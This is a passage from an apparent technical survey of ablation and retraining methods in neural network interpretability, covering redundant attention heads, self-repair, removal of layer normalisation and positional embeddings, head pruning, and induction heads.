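| Interaction | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Removing one head from the intact model (noising) tests whether that head is necessary, but it misses both heads of a pair if either is enough. Restoring one head to a model that lacks both tests whether that head is sufficient, and this misses both if the model needs the pair. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls the first case an OR gate and the second an AND gate, and adds a third, the ADDER gate, in which each head contributes separately to the output. The paper notes that most work on finding circuits relies on noising, so it is liable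 to leave out heads that can substitute for each other.

The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, is the average amount a component adds to the score, taken over every order in which the components could be added to an empty model. If either of two heads, A and B, is enough for a score of 1, adding A raises the score by 1 when A comes first and by 0 when it comes after B, for an average of 0.5. If the model needs both heads, adding A raises the score by 0 when A comes first and by 1 when it comes second, which also averages 0.5. Shapley values therefore divide the credit fairly, but they are the same whether the heads are redundant or both necessary.

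The interaction in the last row does distinguish them. It is

v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither)

where v is the score with only those heads working. A negative value indicates redundancy, and a positive value indicates that the heads work together. But this number can hide structure too. If either head is enough on half the prompts and the model needs both on the other half, every average in the table matches the column where each head adds half.

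*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) addresses this by scoring redundancy and synergy separately. It applies the method to ten heads from the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, using mean ablation. Pairs of name movers and pairs of S-inhibition heads were mostly redundant. The strongest redundancy was between an induction head and a duplicate-token head, which makes sense because both signal that "John" has already appeared.

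*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) reports joint ablations of pairs of heads involved in sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The heads in one group of three worked together, and those in another could substitute for each other. The second group included the two heads in layer 22 that had the largest effects when ablated alone, so its heads must have been only partly redundant.

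Ten heads have 1,024 subsets, and the GPT-2 experiment took about 21 minutes on one processor. All 144 heads have 10,296 pairs, which is still a manageable number to test, but they have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, which is too many to test.

### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers of causation have long argued about cases like the either-or heads. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) borrows an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and each throw would have been enough to break it. If only one of them had thrown, the bottle would still have broken. So if a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, neither throw caused the bottle to break. This example is a case of overdetermination, which corresponds to standing redundancy.

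In a standard example of preemption, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it instead. Mueller classes backup heads as a case of preemption, since they take over only when the usual heads are removed.

According to Mueller, simple ablation would reveal the preempting component but not its backup. This seems right only if the backup compensates partially. If it compensates fully, ablating the preempting component leaves the output unchanged and reveals neither. Wang and colleagues found the name movers because path patching measures a head's direct effect on the output, excluding any effect through changes in other heads.

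Mueller also recommends two kinds of test: ablating components when they are active, and injecting high activations when they are inactive. Together these find both heads in either of the two-head cases. They can still fail with three heads if the model needs at least two of them, no matter which. Removing one head from the intact model then doesn't change its performance, and neither does restoring one head to a model with all three removed, even though all three contribute. Detecting their contribution requires removing or restoring heads in pairs, so some search over sets of components is hard to avoid.

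In 2024, Mueller noted that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Several causes of the same effect usually add up, so removing any one of them makes some difference. The redundant pairs in the 2026 studies don't establish that simultaneous overdetermination occurs, because a joint ablation shows only that one head can compensate for the loss of the other, not whether it was already producing the effect before the other was removed.

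A component can also affect an intermediate step but have little measurable effect on the final output. Mueller re-examined a feature in Pythia-70M that promotes the next item in a sequence such as "1, 2, 3". A previous analysis, which measured effects on the model's next-token prediction, had found nothing feeding into this feature. Mueller instead measured effects on the feature's own activation and found earlier features that detect particular numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences.

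### Self-repair after the GPT-2 result

The evidence for backup heads came from one task in one small model. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for the same effect in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer directly raised or lowered the logit of the intact model's top-ranked token.

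When researchers ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often did more to raise the logit of the token the ablated layer had favoured. They called this the Hydra effect. In one example, they ablated layer 18 and layer 20 increased its contribution. Late MLP blocks that had been lowering the token's logit also lowered it less. These two responses were strongest at the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

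Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on ordinary training text, in several families of models. They measured self-repair on the logit of the correct next token as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the total change in the logit and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head contributed 0.5 directly and the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

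Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and very noisy. When the same head was ablated, later components could make up for almost none of the loss on one token and more than all of it on another. Rushing and Nanda think this incompleteness partly justifies using ablation to find circuits. A few components matter far more than the rest, so they usually still stand out when self-repair hides much of their effect. Ablation is more likely to miss components whose effects are close to the cut-off for inclusion in the circuit.

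### The final normalisation layer

Some self-repair needs no response from any head or MLP block. Just before the model computes its logits, a normalisation layer divides the residual stream by a scale S, which is proportional to the length of the stream's vector. Ablating a head that points the same way as the rest of the stream makes the vector shorter. The layer then divides by a smaller number, S′, which enlarges everything that remains. If no other head or MLP block responds,

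Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the ablated head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, so the 2% change in scale offsets 0.19 of the 0.5. With a ratio of 1.06, the change would be +0.07, so ablating a helpful head would raise the correct logit.

Rushing and Nanda saw both patterns. Among the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M had the most direct effect, the ratio was above 1 for 91% with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head, in the last attention layer, could raise the correct logit even though the head had been contributing positively to it. They suggest either freezing the scale at its normal value or avoiding zero ablation.

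Rushing and Nanda estimate the normalisation layer's contribution to self-repair at about 30%, but it is unclear what this is a share of. They calculate it by dividing the layer's repair by the head's direct effect and limiting the result to between 0 and 100% on each token, but elsewhere they describe it as a share of the self-repair. The two shares would be equal only if self-repair were complete. They treat the figure as a sign that the effect exists rather than a precise measurement.

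### Backup or counterweight?

The weaker opposition from late MLP blocks counts as self-repair, even though no component takes over the work of the ablated one. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a logit, and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. When we ablate the early component, the later one's contribution also falls to zero. The logit drops by 0.3 instead of 1, and the difference of 0.7 is counted as self-repair. Rushing and Nanda traced much of this effect to a small number of neurons in the last MLP block, with different neurons responding on different prompts.

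The most recent work suggests that such opposition is common in intact models. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much of what looks like self-repair is a coupling that exists before any ablation. On the indirect-object task, all seven heads that followed its predicted relationship were counterweights of this kind. The paper also treats the replacement value as a dose, since replacing a component's output with zero changes it by a different amount than replacing it with the mean. If a counterweight responds in proportion, the apparent repair will depend on the value chosen.

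*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar opposition between whole layers. It measures the cosine similarity between the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream (1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular and −1 opposite). In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to partly reverse what the previous layer added, with an average similarity of about −0.2. The pattern was absent early in OLMo 7B's training and had begun to appear by 21% of the way through.

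To check that the later layer was responding to the earlier one, Patrawala and colleagues multiplied the earlier layer's contribution by values from 0 to 2. The later layer opposed the contribution more strongly as it grew, roughly in proportion. When they removed the contribution completely, the later layer sometimes began to write in the same direction as the missing vector. This looks like self-repair, though they caution that complete removal puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. They suggest that layers produce several candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones, but they did not test this explanation.

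Some compensation comes from backups as well as counterweights. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backups by ablating the other components before and after removing the main ones, to see which become more important. Head 10.6, one of the backup name movers in GPT-2 small, contributed +0.07 to the logit difference in the intact model and +0.21 after the name movers were removed. It was already partly active in the intact model, where it placed 0.29 of its attention on the correct name.

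*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both processes in one model. The experiment removed ten retrieval heads (heads that fetch information from earlier in the text) from Pythia-410M, one after another. The backup response grew, while the heads that suppress copied tokens became almost inactive. A further test removed the retrieval heads' direct contribution only from the inputs of selected later heads. The suppression heads again suppressed less, but the backup heads did not respond. In the first experiment, the backup heads must therefore have responded to another change caused by removing the retrieval heads, perhaps one that reached them through components in between.

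Small changes might help to separate the two processes in other models. If we reduce a component by 10%, a proportional counterweight should respond, but a backup that switches on only when the main component fails should not. Full ablation can't distinguish them because both respond to it.

### Does dropout explain the backups?

Wang and colleagues guessed that GPT-2's backup heads came from dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen activations to zero at each step. A network trained this way has to work with some activations missing, so it would plausibly develop backups.

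Dropout can't be the general explanation for self-repair, because the Chinchilla model showed the Hydra effect even though McGrath and colleagues trained it without any form of dropout. They say this disproves the dropout hypothesis, but it shows only that self-repair doesn't require dropout. Dropout may still have encouraged the particular backups in GPT-2 small.

Training with missing parts can make a network more tolerant of losing them. *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout* (2019) reports that models trained with whole layers randomly missing did better when researchers later removed many layers. Patrawala and colleagues, however, did not find their correction between layers in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models, which they suggest may be due to dropout in those designs. Perhaps dropout encourages backups and discourages counterweights. But these model families differ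 in many other ways, so a fair test would train the same model with and without dropout and compare the self-repair.

Dropout isn't needed for a model to compensate for removed components, and the model never suffers such damage in use, so the compensation needs another explanation. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent sometimes breaks components during training, which would make tolerance of failure useful then. Rushing and Nanda favour the idea that each layer improves a draft answer held in the residual stream. Several heads could then be able to do the same job, and later heads would do it only if earlier ones had not.

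They supported this by giving the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally read. The backups began to copy the name. This fits the idea that both kinds of head respond to a shared cue, in which case the model needs no special mechanism for handling damage. However, Rushing and Nanda also report, anecdotally, that induction heads and previous-token heads don't seem to have backups, so the idea can't describe every head.

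### Shapley values over many lesions

To measure each component's part when others may be missing, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, estimate Shapley values by disabling many combinations of components. The general formula is

φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(components before i, plus i) − v(components before i)]

Calculating this exactly for 256 components would require evaluating 2²⁵⁶ combinations, so in practice researchers have to sample orders in which to add the components. Each order takes about 256 evaluations, one after each addition, so 1,000 orders would take about 256,000. Each evaluation means running the model on a whole set of test questions.

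Dixit and colleagues trained small networks with 200 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits. Removing the 40 neurons with the highest Shapley values reduced accuracy to chance in networks trained with a penalty on large weights, but only to 50% in networks trained without it. How widely a network distributes a task across its neurons, and therefore how much accuracy it loses when some are removed, depends partly on how it was trained.

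They then studied Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with eight expert MLP blocks in each of 32 layers. Removing one early expert cut average accuracy by 16% from 87.8%, while removing the other seven experts in its layer made little difference. The intact model scored about 65% on a set of school mathematics problems. Removing the 70 experts with the lowest values for arithmetic lowered that score by 14%, about as much as removing a single high-value expert. Removing the 40 experts with the highest values reduced it to zero.

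The 70 experts may have been contributing to the model's output before they were removed. Dixit and colleagues suggest that these experts may duplicate each other's work, or that the model can shift their tasks to the remaining experts. The second possibility would be a form of preemption.

Shapley values also depend on how components are removed. Suppose heads A and B carry the same information and either is enough, but A also supplies a constant that the next layer needs. Mean ablation preserves the constant, so each head has a Shapley value of 0.5. Under zero ablation, the model fails whenever A is missing and works whenever A is present, so A has a value of 1 and B has a value of 0. Because Shapley values average over all orders of removal, about half of the other components are missing in a typical comparison, so the values may reflect the behavior of badly damaged networks more than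 that of the intact one.

### Predicting the effect of an ablation

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, start from a different aim: to predict what any set of ablations would do to the model's answer on a given example. Their method, COAR, works in three steps:

1. Ablate a random 5 or 10% of the components and record the model's margin, which is the logit of the right answer minus the highest wrong one.
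2. Repeat this many times with different random sets.
3. Fit a linear model that gives each component a score wᵢ and predicts the margin as b + Σ wᵢ, summed over the components still in place.

In their main experiments, on image classifiers, Shah and colleagues used 50,000 random ablations for the smallest model, which had 2,306 components, and 200,000 for the largest, which had 82,944. They then checked COAR's predictions on new random sets. The predictions correlated better with the true margins than those of every other method tested, including adding up the effects of removing components one at a time. If the effects were additive, that sum would have predicted every combination exactly. Shah and colleagues also used COAR's scores to choose ablations that corrected particular mistakes or made a classifier forget a class.

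A linear model can still miss strong redundancy. In the two-head example, if we remove each head independently half the time, the fitted score is 0.5 for each head, whether either head is enough or the network needs both. If we remove each head 10% of the time, the scores are 0.1 when either is enough and 0.9 when the network needs both. These scores distinguish the two cases, but when either head is enough, the linear model predicts that removing both lowers performance by 0.2, whereas the true drop is 1.

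Good average accuracy doesn't rule this out. When 5% of components are missing at random, both members of a particular pair are missing in only one run in 400, so a large error on that pair hardly affects the correlation. A researcher who suspects that two heads compensate for each other should still ablate those two together.

COAR's scores, like Shapley values, describe the effect of a particular kind of ablation. Shah and colleagues set a component's weights to zero in their main experiments. They report that the method can also predict the effects of other kinds of ablation, but this requires running new ablations and fitting new scores.

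## Removing a component and then training further

All the ablations described so far leave the remaining weights as they were. Measuring the removal effect after retraining lets those weights adapt, and a proper comparison needs four networks:

- the *intact* network
- a *control*, which keeps the component but gets the same further training
- the *retrained* network, which loses the component before or during the further training
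- a network *trained without* the component from the start, on as much data as the retrained network saw in total

The gap in performance between the retrained network and the control is the lasting damage from the removal. Comparing the retrained network with the one trained without the component shows whether having the component earlier in training helped. The amount of further training also matters, because recovering within a few hundred steps is a different result from recovering after repeating half of the original training.

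If the network fully recovers, gradient descent can reach a good network without the component when it starts from the remaining trained weights. The intact network may still have been using the component, and training without it from the start might have failed. A failure to recover is also hard to interpret, because a longer run or a different learning rate might have worked.

### Layer normalisation in GPT-2

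GPT-2 models use a kind of normalisation called layer normalisation. If a vector x has entries with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the layer computes

LN(x) = γ · (x − μ)/σ + β

where γ and β are learned weights. Everything here is linear except the division by σ, which differs from token to token. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, replaced σ with a fixed number, its average over the tokens in recent training batches. The "removal" is therefore a mean ablation of σ, and it leaves the rest of the formula in place.

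Making this change everywhere at once damaged the models beyond repair. Baroni and colleagues instead removed one normalisation at a time while training the model on OpenWebText. They treated the normalisations for the MLP blocks, the attention queries and keys, and the attention values (the vectors that heads copy) as separate, which gives 37 in GPT-2 small and 145 in GPT-2 XL. The table shows the training steps at which they removed each group, working from the first layer to the last.

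| Normalisation removed | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Before the MLP blocks | 20–42 | 50–238 |
| Before the queries and keys | 44–66 | 242–430 |
| Before the values | 68–101 | 434–716 |
| Before the final logits | 104 | 722 |
| End of training for the released model | 300 | 800 |

Each step used about half a million tokens, so the whole procedure took roughly 160 million tokens for the small model and 410 million for XL. Baroni and colleagues also added a loss term that penalised variation in σ between positions. Even so, some runs failed because the gradients exploded, most often during the removals before the values.

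They trained a control for the same number of steps with normalisation left in. These are the losses on held-out OpenWebText:

| Model | Original | Control | Without normalisation | Change from original | Change from control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.1006 | 3.0126 | 3.0797 | −0.0209 | +0.0671 |
| Medium | 2.8145 | 2.7390 | 2.7642 | −0.0503 | +0.0252 |
| Large | 2.6623 | 2.6240 | 2.6384 | −0.0239 | +0.0144 |
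| XL | 2.5567 | 2.4799 | 2.5052 | −0.0515 | +0.0253 |

Further training improved the models, while removing normalisation made them slightly worse. The models without normalisation did better than the original models but slightly worse than the control, which was trained further with normalisation kept. Training for longer did not close this gap. Some of it could come from the extra loss term, which the control did not have.

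The XL model without normalisation also has a problem that doesn't show up in its average loss on familiar text. On the Pile, a broader collection of text, its average loss was 130, compared with 2.44 for the original. A very small number of sequences caused the high average, and the median loss was only slightly higher than the original's (1.09 against 1.01). When Baroni and colleagues filtered out sequences containing tokens that never appear in OpenWebText, the gap in average loss fell to 0.025.

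They conclude that layer normalisation "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". This claim is too strong for the original GPT-2 models, which stop working if the division by σ is removed from all their normalisation layers at once. The results do show that a GPT-2 model can predict text nearly as well without this division once its other weights have adapted.

### Studying the model without normalisation

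Baroni and colleagues removed normalisation because it complicates interpretability. Researchers often estimate a head's direct effect on the logits by treating the final scale σ as constant, although removing the head would change it. In GPT-2 small, the average error of this estimate was 49% of the average size of the true effect, and in the control it was 58%. Without normalisation the error is zero, because the scale is constant. For the same reason, the final normalisation layer can no longer contribute to self-repair.

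Attribution patching, by contrast, did not become more accurate. Baroni and colleagues tested it on the residual stream with indirect-object prompts and got very similar results from the original, the control and the model without normalisation, so its errors there must come mostly from other nonlinear parts of the network.

Findings about a model retrained without a component don't necessarily carry over to the original. GPT-2 medium has a few "confidence neurons" in its last MLP block, which write large vectors that affect all the logits about equally. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but a larger vector also makes the final normalisation shrink all the other signals, so the model becomes less confident. When Baroni and colleagues replaced the output of any of the top three confidence neurons with its mean, the loss rose in the original model but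 did not change in the one retrained without normalisation.

### Tapering normalisation out during pretraining

Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, removed normalisation during pretraining instead of afterwards. They trained transformers of 1 to 30 million parameters on TinyStories, a dataset of simple stories, and gave the normalisation layers a shared gate g:

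output = g · (normalised vector) + (1 − g) · (vector × a scale that is the same for every token)

The gate stayed at 1 for the first 5% of training, so the layers worked normally, and then fell smoothly to 0. To avoid a sudden change when the gate began to fall, Kanavalau and colleagues set the new scale to match the normalised vectors as closely as possible.

Each size of model was trained six times. Removing the normalisation inside the transformer's layers but keeping the final normalisation raised the loss by 0.7 to 1.5%. Removing the final normalisation as well raised it by 0.8 to 1.8%, excluding one run with an unusually high loss.

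The final normalisation needed a replacement. Suppose a model has to choose between two tokens and gives the right one a logit of 2 and the wrong one a logit of 0. Its loss is 0.127. If it doubles the length of its final vector, the logits become 4 and 0 and the loss falls to 0.018, although the model has learned nothing new about the text. A final normalisation layer prevents this because it divides the doubled vector by twice as much. Without it, the logits grew rapidly during training. Kanavalau and colleagues suppressed the growth by adding a penalty to the loss,

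λ(s − s_target)²

where s is the size of the final vector, s_target is its average size before the gate began to fall, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. So the final normalisation had been controlling the scale of the output, and a term in the training objective could do that instead. (The main runs that kept the final normalisation also used this penalty.)

They also applied the gradual method to finished GPT-2 models. With all normalisation removed, the small and large models had a lower loss on OpenWebText than with Baroni and colleagues' method, while the medium and XL models had a higher loss. The large model's loss was 2.6230, compared with 2.6240 for the control. This weakens the claim that normalisation gives a small but lasting benefit. The loss after retraining depends on how well the researcher retrains the model, so the measured increase in loss is only an upper limit on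 the increase under the best possible method.

Neither study shows how much normalisation contributes to training, because all of their models had it at the start. Baroni and colleagues mention a toy language model that another researcher trained from scratch without normalisation, but they expect that approach to work only for small models.

### Dropping positional embeddings

An attention head's score for an earlier position doesn't directly depend on how far away that position is, so most transformers use positional embeddings to supply information about word order. Rotary embeddings, the usual kind, rotate each query and key vector by an angle that depends on its token's position, which makes the score for two tokens depend on the distance between them.

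A transformer can also compute token positions without positional embeddings, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. For example, a head that spreads its attention evenly gives the first token a weight of 1/i at position i, and later layers can use that weight to recover i. But models trained without them usually do worse.

In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model needs positional embeddings throughout training. They trained a model of about 500 million parameters for 16,000 steps, or 16 billion tokens, and dropped the embeddings at different points. They report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. The last column converts their figures to differences in loss.

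| When they dropped the embeddings | Final perplexity | Loss compared with keeping them |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 23.77 | +0.090 |
| Step 8,000 | 22.42 | +0.032 |
| Step 14,000 | 21.73 | +0.0005 |
| Never | 21.72 | – |

The training effect is therefore 0.090, while the removal effect after retraining is close to zero if the embeddings stay for the first 14,000 steps. All four models trained for the same total number of steps, so this is much stronger evidence than the invented example at the beginning, where extra training could have explained the same pattern. However, the schedules were not identical, because Gelberg and colleagues raised the learning rate again after dropping the embeddings at step 14,000, to a higher peak than in the original training. They also give only one perplexity per setting, so the difference of 0.01 between the last two rows means little.

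They call positional embeddings a temporary scaffold, which fits these results well. A wooden frame can be essential for building a stone arch that later stands without it.

The method also worked on larger models that other developers had trained. SmolLM-360M, a small open model trained on 600 billion tokens, recovered over 95% of its performance on standard tests after fewer than 5 billion tokens of retraining. With more retraining, its average score reached 53.4%, slightly above the original's 53.1%. But the original didn't have this further training, so we can't tell whether dropping the embeddings helped on these tests.

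For SmolLM, Gelberg and colleagues also normalised the queries and keys, and this may have replaced the component they removed. To check, they retrained with and without the normalisation. At a high learning rate, training failed without it. At a moderate rate, the final loss was slightly lower without it (2.530 against 2.555), so the recovery did not depend on it.

### Why positional embeddings help learning

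Gelberg and colleagues begin their explanation with the random weights at the start of training. All token vectors are then small and similar, so without positional embeddings a head scores all earlier tokens nearly equally. It averages over them and passes on vectors that are again similar, and the same happens in the next layer.

In the extreme case, the text is one token repeated. Every score in a head is then the same, so at position i each token gets 1/i of the attention, whatever the query and key weights are. Changing those weights doesn't change the output, so their gradients are zero and the head can't learn anything from this text about where to attend.

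With rotary embeddings, an attention head can attend by position even when all its queries and keys are identical. Suppose every query and key is the vector (1, 0) and each position adds a rotation of 60°. The scores for distances of 0, 1 and 2 are the cosines of 0°, 60° and 120°, or 1, 0.5 and −0.5. After a softmax, the head puts 55% of its attention on the current token, 33% on the previous one and 12% on the one before that. Training can strengthen or weaken this pattern by changing the weights.

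They proved that, for ordinary text, if the token vectors initially differ by at most a small amount ε, the gradients that would train a head to prefer certain positions are at most a constant times ε. In untrained networks, they also measured these gradients for two common attention patterns: attending to the current token and attending to the previous one. The gradients were much smaller without positional embeddings, and the difference grew in deeper layers.

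This convincingly explains why such networks start slowly. But the analysis covers only the beginning of training, so it doesn't fully explain why the network trained without embeddings was still behind after 16 billion tokens. Training that network for much longer would show whether it catches up.

The model that lost its embeddings at step 14,000 and the one that kept them had nearly equal perplexity on texts of normal length, but they processed longer texts differently. Gelberg and colleagues hid several numbers in texts twice as long as any in training and asked the models to retrieve them. The model that kept its embeddings scored 0%, and the one that lost them scored 28%. A model can therefore recover its old loss without recovering its old computation.

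### Pruning attention heads

Removing a component and retraining is an older method than these studies. In 2019, two groups removed attention heads from translation models and measured the results in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches human translations.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed attention heads without retraining the model. When they set one head at a time to zero in an English–French translation model, only 8 of the 96 encoder heads (those that process the source sentence) changed the score significantly, and removing four of those eight improved it. They could remove about 20% of all the model's heads at once without noticeable harm, but the score fell sharply when they removed more.

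They also removed heads at different stages of training in a smaller German–English model. After one or two passes through the data, the score fell steadily as they removed more heads. From the tenth pass on, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85 to 90% of the score. The model seems to have relied on its heads fairly evenly at first and on fewer of them later. Testing only the finished model would have missed this change, but the experiment doesn't show that the early reliance was necessary for learning.

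Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, trained the model further while removing heads. They multiplied the output of each of the 48 encoder heads in an English–Russian model by a gate and added a penalty for open gates:

total loss = translation loss + λ · (expected number of open gates)

Training then closed the gates of heads that did not help enough to outweigh the penalty. Removing 38 heads lowered the model's score by only 0.15 BLEU on news and similar text, and removing 44 lowered it by 0.25 on film subtitles. Heads with identifiable functions, such as attending to the next word or linking a verb to its object, tended to be removed last.

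The difference between Michel and colleagues' 20% and Voita and colleagues' 79% may not be due to retraining, because the models were different and Voita and colleagues removed heads only from the encoder. The 20% also covers the attention from the decoder (which writes the translation) to the encoder, and Michel and colleagues found that this kind of attention was by far the most sensitive to removal.

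In preliminary experiments, Voita and colleagues found that pruning a trained model gave results 0.2 to 0.6 BLEU better than training a model with the same number of heads from scratch. This suggests that the extra heads helped during training, even though they could be removed afterwards. However, the comparison appears only in a footnote, and the same range also covers models trained from scratch with the gates and penalty. The pruned models may also have had more training in total. Their heads may be distributed differently across layers too, because pruning can leave many heads in one layer and none in another.

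Recent theoretical work tries to predict how many heads a trained network can lose. In the simplified model of *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), this is roughly the number of heads minus the number of hidden features in the data, so a network with eight heads could lose about three if the data had five features. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) relates safe pruning to the total size of the key vectors. Dividing this total among several heads reduces interference between the relations they represent, but heads that are too small can't represent the relations properly. Neither paper makes the comparison with smaller trained networks that Voita and colleagues only sketched.

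### Sudden and lasting loss in songbirds

Biologists face the same problem of interpreting recovery. Otchy and colleagues (2015), cited by Hu and colleagues, found that briefly silencing a song region in zebra finches disrupts singing at once, while the deficits from a permanent lesion fade.

*The Song Must Go On* reports an experiment that cut through HVC, another song region, on both sides of the brain in five adult zebra finches. On the first day the birds sang more slowly, and their syllables were distorted and more variable. The distortion and extra variability disappeared within days. The cut divided HVC but did not remove it, so the surviving tissue may have been enough for normal song.

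Recovery can also leave the underlying circuit altered. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently silenced many of the inhibitory neurons in songbirds' HVC, which severely disrupted the birds' song for 30 to 90 days. The birds eventually sang much as before, but in HVC recordings made with the lights off, single neurons still fired less than normal and one type of brain rhythm was still unusually strong.

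Removing a second part can reveal that it has been compensating for the loss of the first. *Methods matter*, a review of lesion techniques, describes two brain structures that can each trigger rapid eye movements. Permanently destroying either one alone causes only temporary deficits, but destroying both causes lasting ones.

### Telling an idle component from a replaced one

If a network recovers with further training after a component is removed, the component may have done nothing useful, or other parts may now do what it did. Later parts may also have relied on the usual size of the component's output but not on any information in it, as in the example of the component that always outputs 10. Retraining would then only need to adjust a few constants.

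Measuring the loss after the removal but before any retraining helps to separate these cases. Removing an idle component should change nothing, so a large rise in loss rules out idleness. A small rise does not prove that the component was idle, because other components may compensate in the same forward pass.

The amount of retraining needed to restore the loss is also evidence about whether the network has built a new mechanism. It probably hasn't if training only the replacement value and a few other constants is enough. A new mechanism is more likely if recovery requires changes to many weights and a lot of data. The number of training steps is hard to interpret alone because it depends on the learning rate and the data. It would help to compare it with the number needed after removing other components, or with the number the network originally took to learn the behaviour.

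The most direct evidence that a function has moved would be finding the part that now performs it. A researcher can look for a part whose removal does more damage in the retrained network than in the control, then use activation patching to test what that part does. Freezing some weights during retraining narrows the search. Voita and colleagues froze the whole decoder so that it could not learn to take over the function of the missing encoder heads, although the remaining parts of the encoder could still have done so.

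The evidence suggests that other components partly replaced layer normalisation during further training. Removing it did immediate damage, so the original model was using it. In the original GPT-2 medium, the vector at the first token grows to a length of about 3,600, several times the length at other positions. In the model without normalisation, its length stays between about 300 and 500, similar to the other positions. The components that write to the residual stream have learned to keep the vectors at a steady size, which normalisation used to do. The extra loss term encouraged this, but Baroni and colleagues saw the same change in runs without it. Nothing seems to have fully replaced normalisation's control of confidence, though. All the models without normalisation were markedly overconfident, and GPT-2 medium's average uncertainty about the next token (its entropy) fell from 2.86 to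 2.53.

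## Training variant models: the case of induction heads

Retraining a network after removing a component starts from weights that were learned with that component in place. To find out whether a network needs the component to learn, researchers instead train a variant model from scratch, deliberately changing the architecture, data or objective, and compare it with a standard model. Induction heads are a good case because some groups have ablated them and others have trained variants that form more or fewer of them.

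The claim is that induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning, a language model's ability to use text or examples in its prompt to improve at a task without changing its weights. Researchers use "in-context learning" in two senses, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing them. It can mean that a model predicts late tokens in a text better than early ones. It can also mean few-shot learning, where the model sees a few examples in a prompt such as "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" and has to continue with "Cairo".

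### A sudden change early in training

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. The smallest had one layer and the largest had 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning in the first sense, with a score equivalent to

score = loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token

averaged over many texts. Early in training the score was below 0.15. It then rose to about 0.4 within a narrow window, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

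Individual predictions also changed in the way an induction head would change them. On the opening of a Harry Potter book, the models got much better at finishing the name "Dursley" after it had already appeared. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

But something else could have formed at the same time and caused all of this. Olsson and colleagues suggest, for example, that the models might have been learning to combine their layers, which would make induction heads possible along with many other mechanisms.

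They tested the connection with a variant. A standard induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which is why one-layer models don't have any. In the "smeared key" architecture, each head can mix the key at every position with the key at the position before:

k′ⱼ = s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that training sets separately for each head. In "the cat sat on the mat. The cat", a head with s = 0.2 has a key at "sat" that consists mostly of the key for "cat". The query at the second "cat" can match it directly, so the head finds "sat" without any help from an earlier layer.

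With smeared keys, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it sooner than usual. This is good evidence that induction heads produce in-context learning in small models. It also counts against the explanation that in-context learning comes from combining layers, since a one-layer model has no earlier attention layer to build on. But the experiment doesn't completely isolate induction heads, because smeared keys let any head use the previous token for any purpose.

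Olsson and colleagues also ablated heads in models with up to six layers. In the models without MLP blocks, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads. They had no ablations for their large models, and they graded their evidence accordingly:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLP blocks | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
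| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates its evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models as "medium". That seems generous, because the smeared-key experiment was the paper's only intervention with any bearing on large models, and the paper graded it as weak evidence there.

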